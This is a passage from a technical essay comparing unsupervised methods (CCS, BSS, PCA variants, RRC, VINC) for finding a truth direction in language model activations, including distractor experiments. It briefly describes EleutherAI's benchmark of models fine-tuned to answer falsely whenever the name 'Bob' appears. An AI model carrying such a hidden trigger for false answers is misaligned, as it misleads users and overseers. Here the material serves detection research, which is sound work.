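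Having more questions than dimensions rules out most perfect fits, but misleading ones remain. BSS is a form of projection pursuit, a family of methods that search for interesting projections of data. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) studies what such a search can find in normally distributed data with no structure. The results depend on d/n, the ratio of dimensions to data points. If d/n grows without limit, then for any distribution with mean zero, some direction gives projections that approximate it. If d/n settles at a fixed value, some non-normal shapes are still possible. All the projections look normal only when d/n shrinks to zero.

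*Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) presents the first of these results as encouraging, because it means that some projection will show the clusters in data on different cell types. But the theorem also applies to data with no clusters, so a clean split is no evidence that the groups are real.

*Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a 1984 result by Diaconis and Freedman that most random projections of high-dimensional data look approximately normal. A random starting direction for BSS will therefore usually show no clusters, but a thorough search may find apparent clusters even if the data has no real ones.

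### Six hundred questions and thousands of dimensions

Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions per dataset, or 300 for COPA. Their paper does not give the number of entries in each model's activations, so the table uses the numbers for the standard large releases of these models. The table's last column comes from a calculation explained below.

| Models | Entries per activation (d) | Questions per entry, one wording | Contrast differences per entry, nine wordings | BSS loss in pure noise after one refit |
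|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, T5, UnifiedQA | 1,024 | 0.59 | 5.3 | 0.59 |
| DeBERTa | 1,536 | 0.39 | 3.5 | 0.52 |
| GPT-J, T0 | 4,096 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.18 |

With one wording, there are fewer questions than activation dimensions for every model, so the proof applies if the contrast differences are in general position. The researchers pooled about nine wordings per dataset, which gives roughly 5,400 contrast differences and rules out most perfect fits.

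However, nine wordings of one question are correlated samples, as Burns and colleagues themselves say. If the differences between wordings lie within r directions, any direction at right angles to all of these gives a question the same projection in every wording. BSS can then still split the 600 questions in every possible way, provided that d − r is at least 599 and the questions remain in general position. So r can be as high as 425 with 1,024 entries, and 3,497 with 4,096 entries.

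Even 5,400 independent questions could still allow misleading fits. In pure normal noise, a random direction has a BSS loss of about 0.73. We can label each question by the side of zero on which it falls, then use least squares to fit a new direction to those labels. The d entries of the new direction can explain about a fraction d/n of what the old one left unexplained, so the loss falls to about 0.73 × (1 − d/n), which gives the last column of the table. Further rounds can lower it again. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence of real clusters. This doesn't show that noise would reach a lower loss than the correct answers, because fitting a direction to those answers lowers their loss in about the same proportion.

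Yet BSS answered about 70% of the test questions correctly. None of these questions were used to find the direction, so an arbitrary division of the training questions would have scored close to 50% on them. The search must have found a pattern that holds beyond the training questions.

The most likely explanation is that the search was too short to be thorough and, as described earlier, favoured directions with high variance. BSS may have worked partly because its search was less scale-invariant than its loss. A simple experiment could test this inference by whitening the contrast differences, running the search until the loss stops falling, and checking whether accuracy on new questions collapses. T0 would be an especially interesting case because its activation vectors have 4,096 entries, which should make misleading fits easy, yet BSS beat TPC by the widest margin on this model.

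A test of CCS with very little data points the same way. Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, averaging over 32 random samples of each size. It sometimes did well with a single pair, although the results varied a lot between datasets. One pair says almost nothing about which direction is consistent, because nearly any direction can give its two texts confident and opposite answers. But training moves the probe towards that pair's own activations. If truth accounts for enough of the difference between them, this is already a useful direction. (The group means must have come from more than one pair, since subtracting a single text's activation from itself leaves zero.)

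To check for misleading fits, BSS users can compute the loss on questions the search has not used, which requires no labels. The loss should stay low on these questions if the clusters are real, but rise back to about 0.73 if the direction was fitted to normal noise. Choosing among the 20 restarts by this held-out loss would be safer than by the training loss.

### What PCA gains from using scale

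TPC can succeed with far fewer questions than dimensions if the noise is equal in all directions. Even then, some noise directions will look more variable than others by chance in a small sample. If the true noise variance is 1 in each of 4,096 directions, the top component of 600 samples of pure noise has a variance of about 13.

Truth must stand out from these chance effects. Let |m|² be the variance due to truth and σ² the noise variance in each direction. Random matrix theory shows that, for large n and d, the top component contains information about truth only if

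|m|²/σ² > √(d/n).

For d = 4,096 and n = 600, the threshold is √6.83, or about 2.6. Truth can exceed this threshold while contributing less than 0.07% of the total variance, because the noise is spread over thousands of directions. If d is 1,024 and n stays the same, the threshold falls to about 1.3.

Accuracy rises quickly above the threshold. The table uses the standard formula for the angle between the top component and the truth direction, with d = 4,096, n = 600 and normally distributed noise.

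| Truth variance divided by noise variance | Accuracy of the top component | Accuracy of the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 96% |
| 4 | 82% | 98% |
| 10 | 99% | 99.9% |

In the last row, TPC gets 99% of new questions right from data on which every possible division has a BSS loss of zero. The extra information comes from TPC's assumption that noise is equal in all directions. Rescaling the network can make that assumption false, and PCA may then pick out the noise, as in the earlier examples.

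Davis and colleagues describe the same trade-off for clustering methods in general. A method that gives the same answer after any linear transformation cannot use prior knowledge about the clusters' positions or the noise. If truth is known to have much more variance than the noise in any direction, fast methods need a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Without that knowledge, the known fast methods need closer to d².

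### Clustering whitened data

There are fast scale-invariant methods that work with enough data. *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* first whitens the data, which makes the variance equal in every direction, so ordinary PCA can no longer single one out. It then gives points near the centre more weight and applies PCA again.

The paper illustrates the idea with two clusters of points. The first coordinate is −1 in one cluster and 1 in the other, and the second is spread evenly between −√3 and √3 in both. Both coordinates have variance 1, so PCA has no single top direction. Rescaling each point to lie at distance 1 from the centre reduces the variance to about 0.60 for the first coordinate and 0.40 for the second, so the top principal component now separates the clusters. The second coordinate shrinks more because its largest values belong to the points that move inwards the most.

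The full algorithm multiplies each point's weight by a factor that falls smoothly with its distance from the centre. With two balanced clusters, this reduces the variance along every direction, but least along the direction that separates them. If one cluster is larger, its centre lies closer to the overall mean, so its points get more weight and the weighted mean shifts towards it. The algorithm then uses the direction of that shift, so it can handle unbalanced answers, which the BSS loss handles badly.

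The paper proves that this works for two normally distributed clusters if some direction separates them by enough standard deviations, however noisy the other directions are. The required number of examples grows polynomially with the dimension, and could be very large in practice because the reweighting changes the variances only slightly. With balanced clusters and 4,096 dimensions, the change is roughly one part in 8,000, which is too small to detect with a few thousand questions.

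Davis and colleagues study a loss that is almost the same as that of BSS. They look for a direction β that minimises the average of

(|βᵀx| − 1)²,

so that every projection lies close to 1 or −1. For a direction that puts half the questions on each side of zero, this loss at the best length of β is exactly half the BSS loss. Their paper came out before BSS, so applying its theorems to BSS is an inference, but the algebra makes it a fairly safe one for balanced data.

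Davis and colleagues prove that the direction with the lowest loss gives the lowest possible error rate if the clusters are well separated and n, the number of examples, is much larger than d log n, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The original experiments had 5,400 questions and 1,024 entries, which makes d log n about 8,800, so the theorem doesn't cover them. When n was less than d in their simulations, Davis and colleagues assigned the maximum error of 50%.

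Finding that best direction seems to take exponential time. A faster alternative whitens the data, gives distant points more weight and takes the direction with the smallest weighted variance. It then repeatedly fits a direction to the current groups and regroups the points by sign. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this needs about d² examples for activations with d entries, which is about a million when d is 1,024 and 17 million when d is 4,096.

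The following calculation helps explain why so many are needed. Suppose whitened data contain two perfectly tight, balanced clusters along one direction, and c is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one being tested. The kurtosis of the projections is then 3 − 2c⁴, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has c² of about 1/4,096, which lowers the kurtosis by about one ten-millionth. With 5,400 questions, the sampling error in the kurtosis is about 0.07. The data therefore give almost no indication of which way to move from the starting direction.

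### Is the slow search unavoidable?

Davis and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm with a running time polynomial in the size of the data can beat random guessing when n is well above d but well below d². The conjecture covers the case where the clusters are well separated but truth has no more variance than the noisiest direction.

Their simulations fit the conjecture. They tested three fast methods on up to 922 points in up to 115 dimensions, and an exact solver on up to 238 points in 29 dimensions. The number of points needed grew roughly in proportion to the dimension d for the solver and to d² for the fast methods. They also proved that some broad families of fast algorithms fail with too few points, although one of these proofs applies only to fewer than about d^1.5 points.

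Another of their results matters for a gradient search like the one in BSS. Even with unlimited data, their loss has points at right angles to the effect of truth where the slope is zero and the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction. A search that moves downhill can get stuck near such a point. Random starting points in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to the effect of truth, so this may happen often.

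*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) refutes the conjecture in one extreme case. If there is no noise along the direction that separates the clusters, the paper's algorithm recovers every label from only d + 1 examples. Any d + 1 vectors with d entries satisfy a linear equation, and the unknown labels must satisfy the same equation. Few sets of whole numbers satisfy it, and a method from number theory can find them.

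This wouldn't help with activations, which are noisy in every direction. According to the paper, even a small amount of noise breaks the algorithm, and a noisy version of a closely related problem is provably hard under a standard cryptographic assumption. Zadik and colleagues also show that when the number of examples is below d by a fixed proportion, no method can reliably recover all the labels, however long it runs. Their result is for one specific model of the data, but it and the zero-loss proof both suggest that the obstacle is a lack of information, not just slow computation.

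These results apply only when the truth feature does not have unusually high variance. If it does, a method that uses scale can find it with much less data. The conjecture is therefore compatible with TPC's success, and with BSS's success if the BSS search favoured high-variance directions.

### Whitening part of the way

A method can also use scale without relying on it entirely. Partial whitening adds a multiple λ of the identity matrix I to the covariance matrix C, so it multiplies the data by (C + λI)^(−1/2) instead of C^(−1/2). A principal component with variance v then has variance

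v/(v + λ).

Components with variance far above λ end up with variance close to 1, as they would after full whitening, while those with variance far below λ stay small. Setting λ to zero gives full whitening, and a very large λ changes only the data's overall scale.

Partial whitening does not affect TPC, because it keeps the components in the same order. It does affect k-means. On fully whitened data with balanced groups, k-means searches for the same division as BSS. It searches for the division whose group centres are furthest from the overall mean, so we can score a division by the square of that distance.

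The next example adapts the one in which a noisy direction misled TPC. Truth contributes a variance of 1 along its own direction, where the noise variance is 0.01. A second direction contains only noise, with variance 4, and another 4,000 noise directions have variance 0.001 each. The example uses 600 balanced questions. The table gives approximate scores for three divisions. Scores for very large λ are multiplied by λ to keep them readable.

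| Division | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | Very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answers | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Split along the noisy direction | 1 | 0.64 | 2.55 |
| A random division | 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With full whitening, all divisions tie, as the zero-loss proof shows they must. Without whitening, the noisy direction ranks first. The correct answers rank first only with partial whitening (the middle column), because it removes most of the noisy direction's advantage without making the 4,000 minor directions as important as the rest.

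BSS needs a further change, because partial whitening would affect its search but not its loss. One could change the loss by keeping θ at length one and adding λ to each of the three variances in the formula. For balanced groups, the best division would then be the one that is best under the k-means objective on partially whitened data.

Partial whitening brings back some dependence on scale. If the network in this example stored truth at half the scale, the correct answers would still score highest with λ = 0.1, at about 0.71. At a third of the scale, they would score only 0.52, below the noisy direction. A smaller λ makes the search less sensitive to scale but gives the minor directions more influence.

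A simpler option is to keep the top 50 or so components and run BSS on those alone, which would leave 12 questions per dimension even with a single wording. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) studies this kind of restriction to a subspace. Keeping only the top components fits Burns's experience that a good direction was often among the top two, but it would miss truth if the network stored it at a small scale. In either approach, the held-out loss can be used to choose λ or the number of components without labels. Burns and colleagues report no experiments of this kind, so it is unknown how much this would improve accuracy on real contrast pairs.

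## Can one variance be measured against another?

Whitening leaves PCA with nothing to rank because it divides the variance of the contrast differences by itself. Dividing by a different variance avoids this. A contrast pair contains two texts, so along any direction we can compute the variance of the single texts as well as the variance of their differences. If a network stores a feature at three times the scale, both variances become nine times larger and their ratio stays the same. Schouten and Bloem developed a method that compares these two variances. They wanted to explain CCS, but the method's invariance to scale follows from their formulas.

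### Sums, differences and single texts

The method addresses a weakness in the CCS consistency term. If activations hardly vary along a direction, every projection is near zero and every probability is near 0.5, so the two probabilities in a pair sum to about one whether or not the direction represents anything. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on consistency alone, the probes had almost no component along the top principal components. The confidence term counteracts this by favouring high-variance directions, but that is unhelpful when truth has low variance. Schouten and Bloem therefore look for a direction along which the sum of the two texts' projections is small relative to how much the projections vary.

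For N pairs of texts, let X⁺ be the matrix whose rows are the centred activations of the first text in each pair, and let X⁻ be the same for the second text. Stacking the two gives a matrix X with 2N rows. The displacement matrix D = X⁺ − X⁻ contains the contrast differences, and the commonality matrix K = X⁺ + X⁻ contains the sums, which keep what the two texts share.

The first version of the method, Difference-Relative Contrast (DRC), takes the top eigenvector of

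DᵀD − XᵀX = −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺).

The right-hand side contains only products of one text's activation with the other's. DRC is therefore TPC without the two terms that reward variance in the single texts. It finds the unit direction along which the two halves of a pair have the most negative covariance.

Ratio-Relative Contrast (RRC) instead maximises

θᵀDᵀDθ / θᵀXᵀXθ.

The best direction θ satisfies DᵀDθ = ωXᵀXθ, where ω is the ratio. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem because it has a second matrix, XᵀX, on the right. Standard software solves both generalised and ordinary eigenvalue problems directly, without random starts.

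Using K instead of D gives nothing new, because their ratios add up to 2 for any direction. The direction that shrinks the sums most therefore also enlarges the differences most.

### Four features on one scale

Suppose the two halves of a pair have the same variance v along some direction, and their projections have correlation r. Their difference has variance 2v(1 − r), so dividing by the variance of a single text gives

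2(1 − r).

The ratio in the paper is half of this, 1 − r, because XᵀX sums over twice as many rows as DᵀD. The factor of two doesn't affect which direction has the largest ratio. If the halves have unequal variances, the maximum is slightly lower. With variances 4 and 1 and a correlation of −1, for example, the ratio before halving is 3.6 instead of 4.

Here is an invented example with four unrelated features. The DRC score is the variance of the difference minus the variances of the two single texts.

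| Feature | Variance in each text | r | Variance of the difference | DRC score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, which always flips | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Pleasantness, which partly flips | 9 | −0.2 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Independent noise | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Topic, which both texts share | 25 | 1 | 0 | −50 | 0 |

TPC and DRC both select pleasantness, while the ratio selects truth. Suppose an equivalent network stores truth at twice the scale. The variance of the truth difference rises to 16 and the DRC score for truth rises to 8, so DRC switches to truth, while TPC still selects pleasantness. The ratio for truth is 4 in both networks.

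The same holds for any invertible matrix A. Multiplying the activations by A changes DᵀD to ADᵀDAᵀ and XᵀX to AXᵀXAᵀ. As with the BSS loss, replacing θ by (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ cancels the change, so all ratios and classifications stay the same. Like TPC, DRC depends on scale because it compares only directions of length one.

RRC amounts to whitening the single texts and then applying PCA to their differences. The variance of the differences still depends on r after whitening, so they are not white. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation also gives variances of 2(1 − r), but only along the coordinate axes. RRC gives them along every direction, so its result doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

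### Did the ratio find truth more often?

Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on nine datasets, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They ran CCS from 30 random starts. Where CCS gave stable results, DRC and RRC came within two percentage points of its median accuracy. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for the cases where the methods differed most. EntailmentBank and SNLI are datasets about whether one statement follows from others.

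| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest, median, highest | TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, full stop | 92, 92, 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Cities, full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92, 93, 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48, 93, 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |

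The first three rows are the cases where TPC fell to near chance. Results in an appendix to the paper confirm that another direction had more variance than truth in these cases. The second principal component of the contrast differences classified 97% of the Cities pairs and 92% of the Amazon reviews correctly, and the fourth reached 94% on Comparisons. DRC and RRC found an equally good direction without labels.

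On EntailmentBank and SNLI, the new methods did better than the worst CCS runs but mostly worse than the median run. Beating the worst runs is a smaller advantage than it looks, because CCS users normally train several probes and keep the one with the lowest loss.

These results are not evidence that scale invariance improves accuracy. DRC depends on scale, yet its accuracy was within two points of RRC's in 17 of the 18 comparisons and nine points higher in the other, SNLI at the answer token. Both methods probably beat TPC because they discount variance that a direction already has in the single texts. The test suggested earlier for BSS, shrinking the activations along the truth direction, would show whether scale invariance helps.

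### What the eigenvalues show

An eigenvalue problem returns a list of directions, each with its own score. If a dataset isolates one feature, the first score should be much higher than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern in the Amazon reviews. The scores were more even for SNLI, and generally for the datasets on which CCS was unreliable.

Two scores stood out on COPA. To interpret the first direction, Schouten and Bloem looked at the answers with the most extreme projections. For a question about the likely effect of a host serving dinner to his guests, "His guests went hungry" had a projection of 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" had one of −2.3. Across such examples, the direction seemed to separate bad events from good ones. Answers about pressing a gas pedal, which differ little in pleasantness, had projections close to zero. This is an informal reading of selected examples,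 but it explains why a method that looks for flips would fail on COPA.

The second direction classified 70% of the COPA questions correctly, slightly better than the best CCS run. The second principal component did just as well, at 71%, so finding this direction did not require the new method. Someone without labels would still have to work out which of the two directions represents truth.

The published scores come from DRC, so they also depend on scale. A single high score could mean that only one feature flips, or that the network stores one of several flipping features at a large scale. RRC scores would be easier to interpret because 2(1 − r) always lies between 0 and 4.

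### More than one feature at a time

Researchers can use the same approach to look for several features on purpose. Schouten and Bloem took statements that place a city in a country and varied both the country and the presence of "not". For Paris, the four versions would be "Paris is in France" (true), "Paris is not in France" (false), "Paris is in Japan" (false) and "Paris is not in Japan" (true).

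They added the four activations for each city and used DRC to find the directions along which the variance shrinks most. Stacking the differences between all six pairs of versions gives the same directions. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements that mention the right country from those that mention the wrong one, regardless of "not", and the third separated statements with "not" from those without it. This agrees with Bürger and colleagues' earlier finding that models represent truth and negation in a shared subspace.

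Four versions of a sentence can differ from their average in at most three independent ways, so finding three directions is not surprising. It is more informative that each direction matched a recognisable feature, since the method could have returned mixtures of features. The order of the three directions depends on how strongly the model scales each feature.

### Reading a feature and changing it

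Researchers use probes to classify texts and add vectors to activations to change a model's behaviour. Schouten and Bloem point out that these two tasks may need different directions. A classifier needs a direction n that puts the two texts of a pair on opposite sides of a boundary, while an intervention needs a direction t that leads from one text's activation to the other's.

Suppose truth moves an activation by ±(1, 0), and an unrelated feature, which both texts share, moves it along (1, 1). Then t is (1, 0). Projecting onto (1, 0) mixes truth with the unrelated feature, so the best n is (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1). Intervening with n would be a mistake because it would also change the unrelated feature, since (1, −1) equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1).

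Schouten and Bloem hoped that the sums in K would identify n and the differences in D would identify t. They showed algebraically that this cannot work, since both matrices lead to the same solution. They left the search for separate methods to future work.

The ratio may already be enough to find both directions. In the example, if truth and the unrelated feature each have variance 1, DRC returns about (1, −0.62), which is neither n nor t. RRC returns (1, −1), which is n. The covariance matrix of the single texts has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is t. Real activations are noisier, so this would need testing. The two directions should also be kept separate because rescaling the activations by A changes t to At but changes n to (Aᵀ)⁻¹n, so they cannot coincide in every equivalent network.

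### VINC: adding the terms instead of dividing them

In 2023, EleutherAI extended TPC with a method called VINC ("variance, invariance, negative covariance"), which uses several paraphrases of each text. VINC averages the activations over the paraphrases and rewards variance between questions and negative covariance within pairs. It also penalises variance among the paraphrases of one text. An optional fourth term uses labels to reward the direction from the average false text to the average true one, and the method with this term is called VINC-S. Each term has an adjustable weight, and the solution is the top eigenvector of the weighted sum.

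VINC becomes TPC on the averaged activations when variance and negative covariance have equal weight and the other terms have none, and it becomes DRC when only negative covariance is used. Because VINC compares directions of length one, it depends on scale whatever the weights. Dividing the reward by the variance among paraphrases, instead of subtracting it, would remove this dependence.

EleutherAI tested the method on its Quirky Models benchmark, which has 12 datasets and models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. For the VINC-S tests, EleutherAI trained probes on easy questions in truthful "Alice" prompts and applied them to harder questions in "Bob" prompts. The measure was the probability that a random true answer scores higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With one set of prompt templates, the average over all layers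 was 0.648 for the best weights, 0.63 for the labelled difference in averages, and 0.611 for TPC.

EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. The best weights came from a search over many combinations, so even their small lead is overstated. The probes also used activations from the answer token, which the fine-tuning had not covered.

Across all layers, the negative covariance term lowered the VINC-S scores while the variance term helped, which conflicts with the success of DRC on Llama-2-7b. The results may differ because Schouten and Bloem used one middle layer and the same kind of questions for training and testing, while EleutherAI tested whether probes carry over to prompts in which the model answers falsely. Still, the conflict makes it risky to assume that discounting variance will help in general.

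### Contrastive PCA

Biologists had already faced a similar problem with variance. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, start from two datasets, a target that contains the pattern of interest and a background that doesn't. They look for the direction of length one that maximises

target variance − α × background variance,

where α is a number that the user chooses. In one test, they placed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA mostly picked up variation in the grass. With separate grass photographs as the background and α set to 2, the two digits formed separate clusters.

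DRC is contrastive PCA with the contrast differences as the target, the stacked single texts as the background, and α equal to 2. The factor is 2 because DRC subtracts the variances of both texts in a pair, while the background variance is their average. Subtracting variances causes errors in small samples as well as under rescaling. de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, simulated a pattern that doubled the variance along two low-variance directions. With 1,000 samples, chance errors along high-variance directions were larger than the real difference, and subtraction with α equal to 1 picked the wrong directions. Dividing the difference by the total variance in both datasets picked the right ones.

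The same calculation applies to contrast pairs. Suppose a noise direction has variance 100 in each text, with no true correlation between the halves of a pair. With 600 pairs, chance typically moves its DRC score about 8 away from zero, more than the score of 2 for truth in the earlier table. The error in the ratio is only about 0.08, although a search over thousands of directions will find larger errors.

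Adjusting α can compensate, but nothing in unlabelled data shows which value is right. De Oliveira and colleagues applied contrastive PCA to happy and angry faces, with neutral faces of the same people as the background. With α at 0.2, the faces formed two clean clusters by skin colour. With α at 1.7, they separated by expression, but less cleanly, so someone choosing α for the cleanest clusters would have chosen the wrong value.

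Carilli, Jackson and Pachter (2025), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I*, argue that the difference only approximates the ratio of target to background variance. They call the ratio scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying a whole covariance matrix by a constant leaves the directions unchanged. The argument with A shows that the ratio is unaffected even when each direction has a different scale, as long as both datasets undergo the same transformation.

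| Method | Quantity it maximises | Scale-invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| TPC | Variance of the differences | No |
| DRC | Variance of the differences minus the variances of the two single texts | No |
| RRC | Variance of the differences divided by variance of the single texts | Yes |
| VINC | Weighted sum of variance terms | No |
| Contrastive PCA | Target variance minus α times background variance | No |
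| Ratio version of contrastive PCA | Target variance divided by background variance | Yes |

In *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition*, Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025) object to calling such methods unsupervised, because a researcher who sorts data into two matrices has in effect labelled the data. The objection is weaker for contrast pairs. The researcher knows that exactly one text in each pair is true, but once the centring is done, RRC gives the same direction whichever text comes first.

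### When the ratio breaks down

RRC divides by the variance of the single texts, so that variance must be above zero in every direction. After centring, N pairs span at most 2N − 2 directions, so activations with 4,096 entries require at least 2,049 pairs. With fewer pairs, for almost any division of the questions into two groups, some direction matches the division and gives the two texts of every pair exactly opposite projections. All these divisions tie for the highest possible ratio. Removing the directions with no variance prevents division by zero but does not break these ties.

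The usual remedy is to add a constant μ to the variance in the denominator along every unit direction. Carilli and colleagues recommend this when the background matrix is singular. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar adjustment that moves gradually from ordinary PCA to the pure ratio. This method separated handwritten digits over a much wider range of settings than the original contrastive PCA did.

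Adding any such constant makes the ratio depend on scale again. In the earlier table, adding μ = 0.1 lowers the ratio for truth from 4 to 3.6 and the ratio for pleasantness from 2.40 to 2.37, so truth still has the higher ratio. With μ = 1, the ratio falls to 2.0 for truth and 2.2 for pleasantness, so the method wrongly picks pleasantness. If truth were stored at twice the scale, it would have the higher ratio again.

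More data would solve the division by zero, but RRC still could not distinguish truth from other features that flip. Any feature that takes opposite values in the two texts of every pair has a ratio of 4, however little it varies. If the model represents the truth of some answers wrongly or weakly, truth might have a correlation of only −0.8 and a ratio of 3.6. Another feature that flips perfectly would then rank above truth, even if its variance were too small for TPC to detect it.

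## What happens when another feature forms the stronger cluster?

Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to prompts to test whether unsupervised methods would still find truth. In most of their tests on film reviews, the methods found the added feature instead.

They tested three models: T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the much larger Chinchilla-70B, which predicts the next token. They compared TPC, CCS, and two-cluster k-means run on the contrast differences. Untrained random probes gave a lower limit for accuracy, and supervised probes an upper one. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, not just the one with the lowest loss.

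### Banana and shed

In the first test, each text ended with its verdict, "positive" or "negative", followed by an unrelated word. A random half of the reviews got "Banana" and the rest got "Shed". Both texts in a pair got the same word.

On Chinchilla, TPC and k-means sorted the reviews by the extra word, and their accuracy on sentiment, which was high without the extra words, fell to 50%. CCS results depended on the random start, and many runs matched the extra word 100% of the time. A plot of the top three components showed the reviews grouped clearly by the extra word and less clearly by sentiment. The activations still contained sentiment, but not along the direction with the most variance.

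The results for other datasets fit the same explanation. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify a text's topic, the right answer lay along Chinchilla's first principal component and the extra word along the second. TPC and k-means scored well. On T5-11B, all the unsupervised methods scored near chance on DBpedia, although a supervised probe could solve the task. The extra words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, but some CCS runs still found them.

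### Alice's opinion

The second test used a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her verdict, which was random. TPC, k-means and CCS, when applied to Chinchilla, all predicted Alice's verdict instead of the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL required several emphatic repetitions. Using other layers of Chinchilla did not help.

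Farquhar and colleagues point out that the feature may only record whether the answer repeats the word Alice used, so this result doesn't show that the methods found a representation of her beliefs. More broadly, they worry that a model able to simulate many people's beliefs could have a consistent, truth-like feature for each person. They therefore doubt Burns's plan to list the few truth-like features and test each one. They expect the list to be long, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

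In the third test, Alice's opinion was only implied. The prompt gave three examples of her naming the topic of a text, and she answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. TPC and k-means still answered correctly. However, a plot of the contrast differences showed four clusters, divided both by the right answer and by whether the text was about a company.

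On T5-FLAN-XXL, the first component tracked the right answer and the second tracked whether the text was about companies. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this order was mostly luck. A modest rescaling of the activations could reverse it, and TPC would then sort the texts by the company feature.

### Changing the instructions

The fourth test varied the prompt instead of adding a distracting feature. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with three prompts. The first asked whether an answer was true. The second added instructions to take the question literally and avoid myths, and the third presented these instructions as given to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the first prompt and better with the other two, especially for TPC and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't be sensitive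 to such changes.

The instructions might instead have changed what the model represents. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, using Mistral-7B and a different dataset of true and false claims, and their results help separate these explanations. Supervised probes reached 81% accuracy with all three prompts, while TPC reached 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with each of the others. Since probes trained with labels could read truth equally well under every prompt, the instructions probably changed truth's share of the variance. Laurito and colleagues attribute the result to a change in the knowledge feature, but that explanation fits the constant supervised accuracy less well.

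### Agreement between TPC and CCS

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of TPC and CCS question by question. The two methods always agreed more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. Two methods with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 68% of questions.

This test is easy to pass, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose two methods both answer the easiest 60% of questions correctly and guess independently on the rest. Each is 80% accurate, and they agree on 80% of questions, even though their answers to the hard ones are unrelated. The tests with Alice's stated opinion are stronger evidence that TPC and CCS behave alike, because both methods followed the same wrong feature.

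### Two theorems about the CCS loss

CCS rewards consistency, which might seem to protect it from irrelevant features. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss alone gives no such protection. Their first theorem starts from any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed". A probe with

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

gives probabilities that sum to one, and one of them is always zero. Its CCS loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value, and its answers match h on every question.

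The second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. It shows that any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the original probe gives a different answer, the new probe replaces the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first pair sums to 1.1 and the second to 0.9, so the consistency penalty is 0.1², or 0.01, for both.

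The second theorem requires a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so it would be 0.2² = 0.04 before the change and 0.1² = 0.01 after it. The corrected term uses the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.1 in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues also used this version in their experiments.

They caution that the theorems prove such probes exist, not that CCS will learn them or can even express them. A CCS probe must base its probabilities on a single direction, so it can match a feature only if the activations represent that feature along some direction. The exception is when there are too few pairs to rule out arbitrary fits. Which feature CCS finds also depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. The theorems therefore remove one argument for expecting CCS to find truth, but the evidence for what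 it finds instead comes only from the experiments.

### Why a shared word doesn't cancel

The "Banana" result is puzzling because both texts in a pair contain the same extra word, so its effect should cancel in the contrast difference. That effect can remain only if the extra word changes the effect of the answer word.

Let y be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". In a simple model, the two activations are

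"positive" text: a + wu + ½wv + ½ym

"negative" text: −a + wu − ½wv − ½ym.

Here a is the effect of the answer word, m is the effect of truth and u is the part of the extra word's effect that is the same in both texts. The vector v represents an interaction, which is positive for "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and negative for the other two combinations. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 2a + wv + ym, and centring removes 2a. The shared effect u has disappeared, but the contrast difference is still

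wv + ym.

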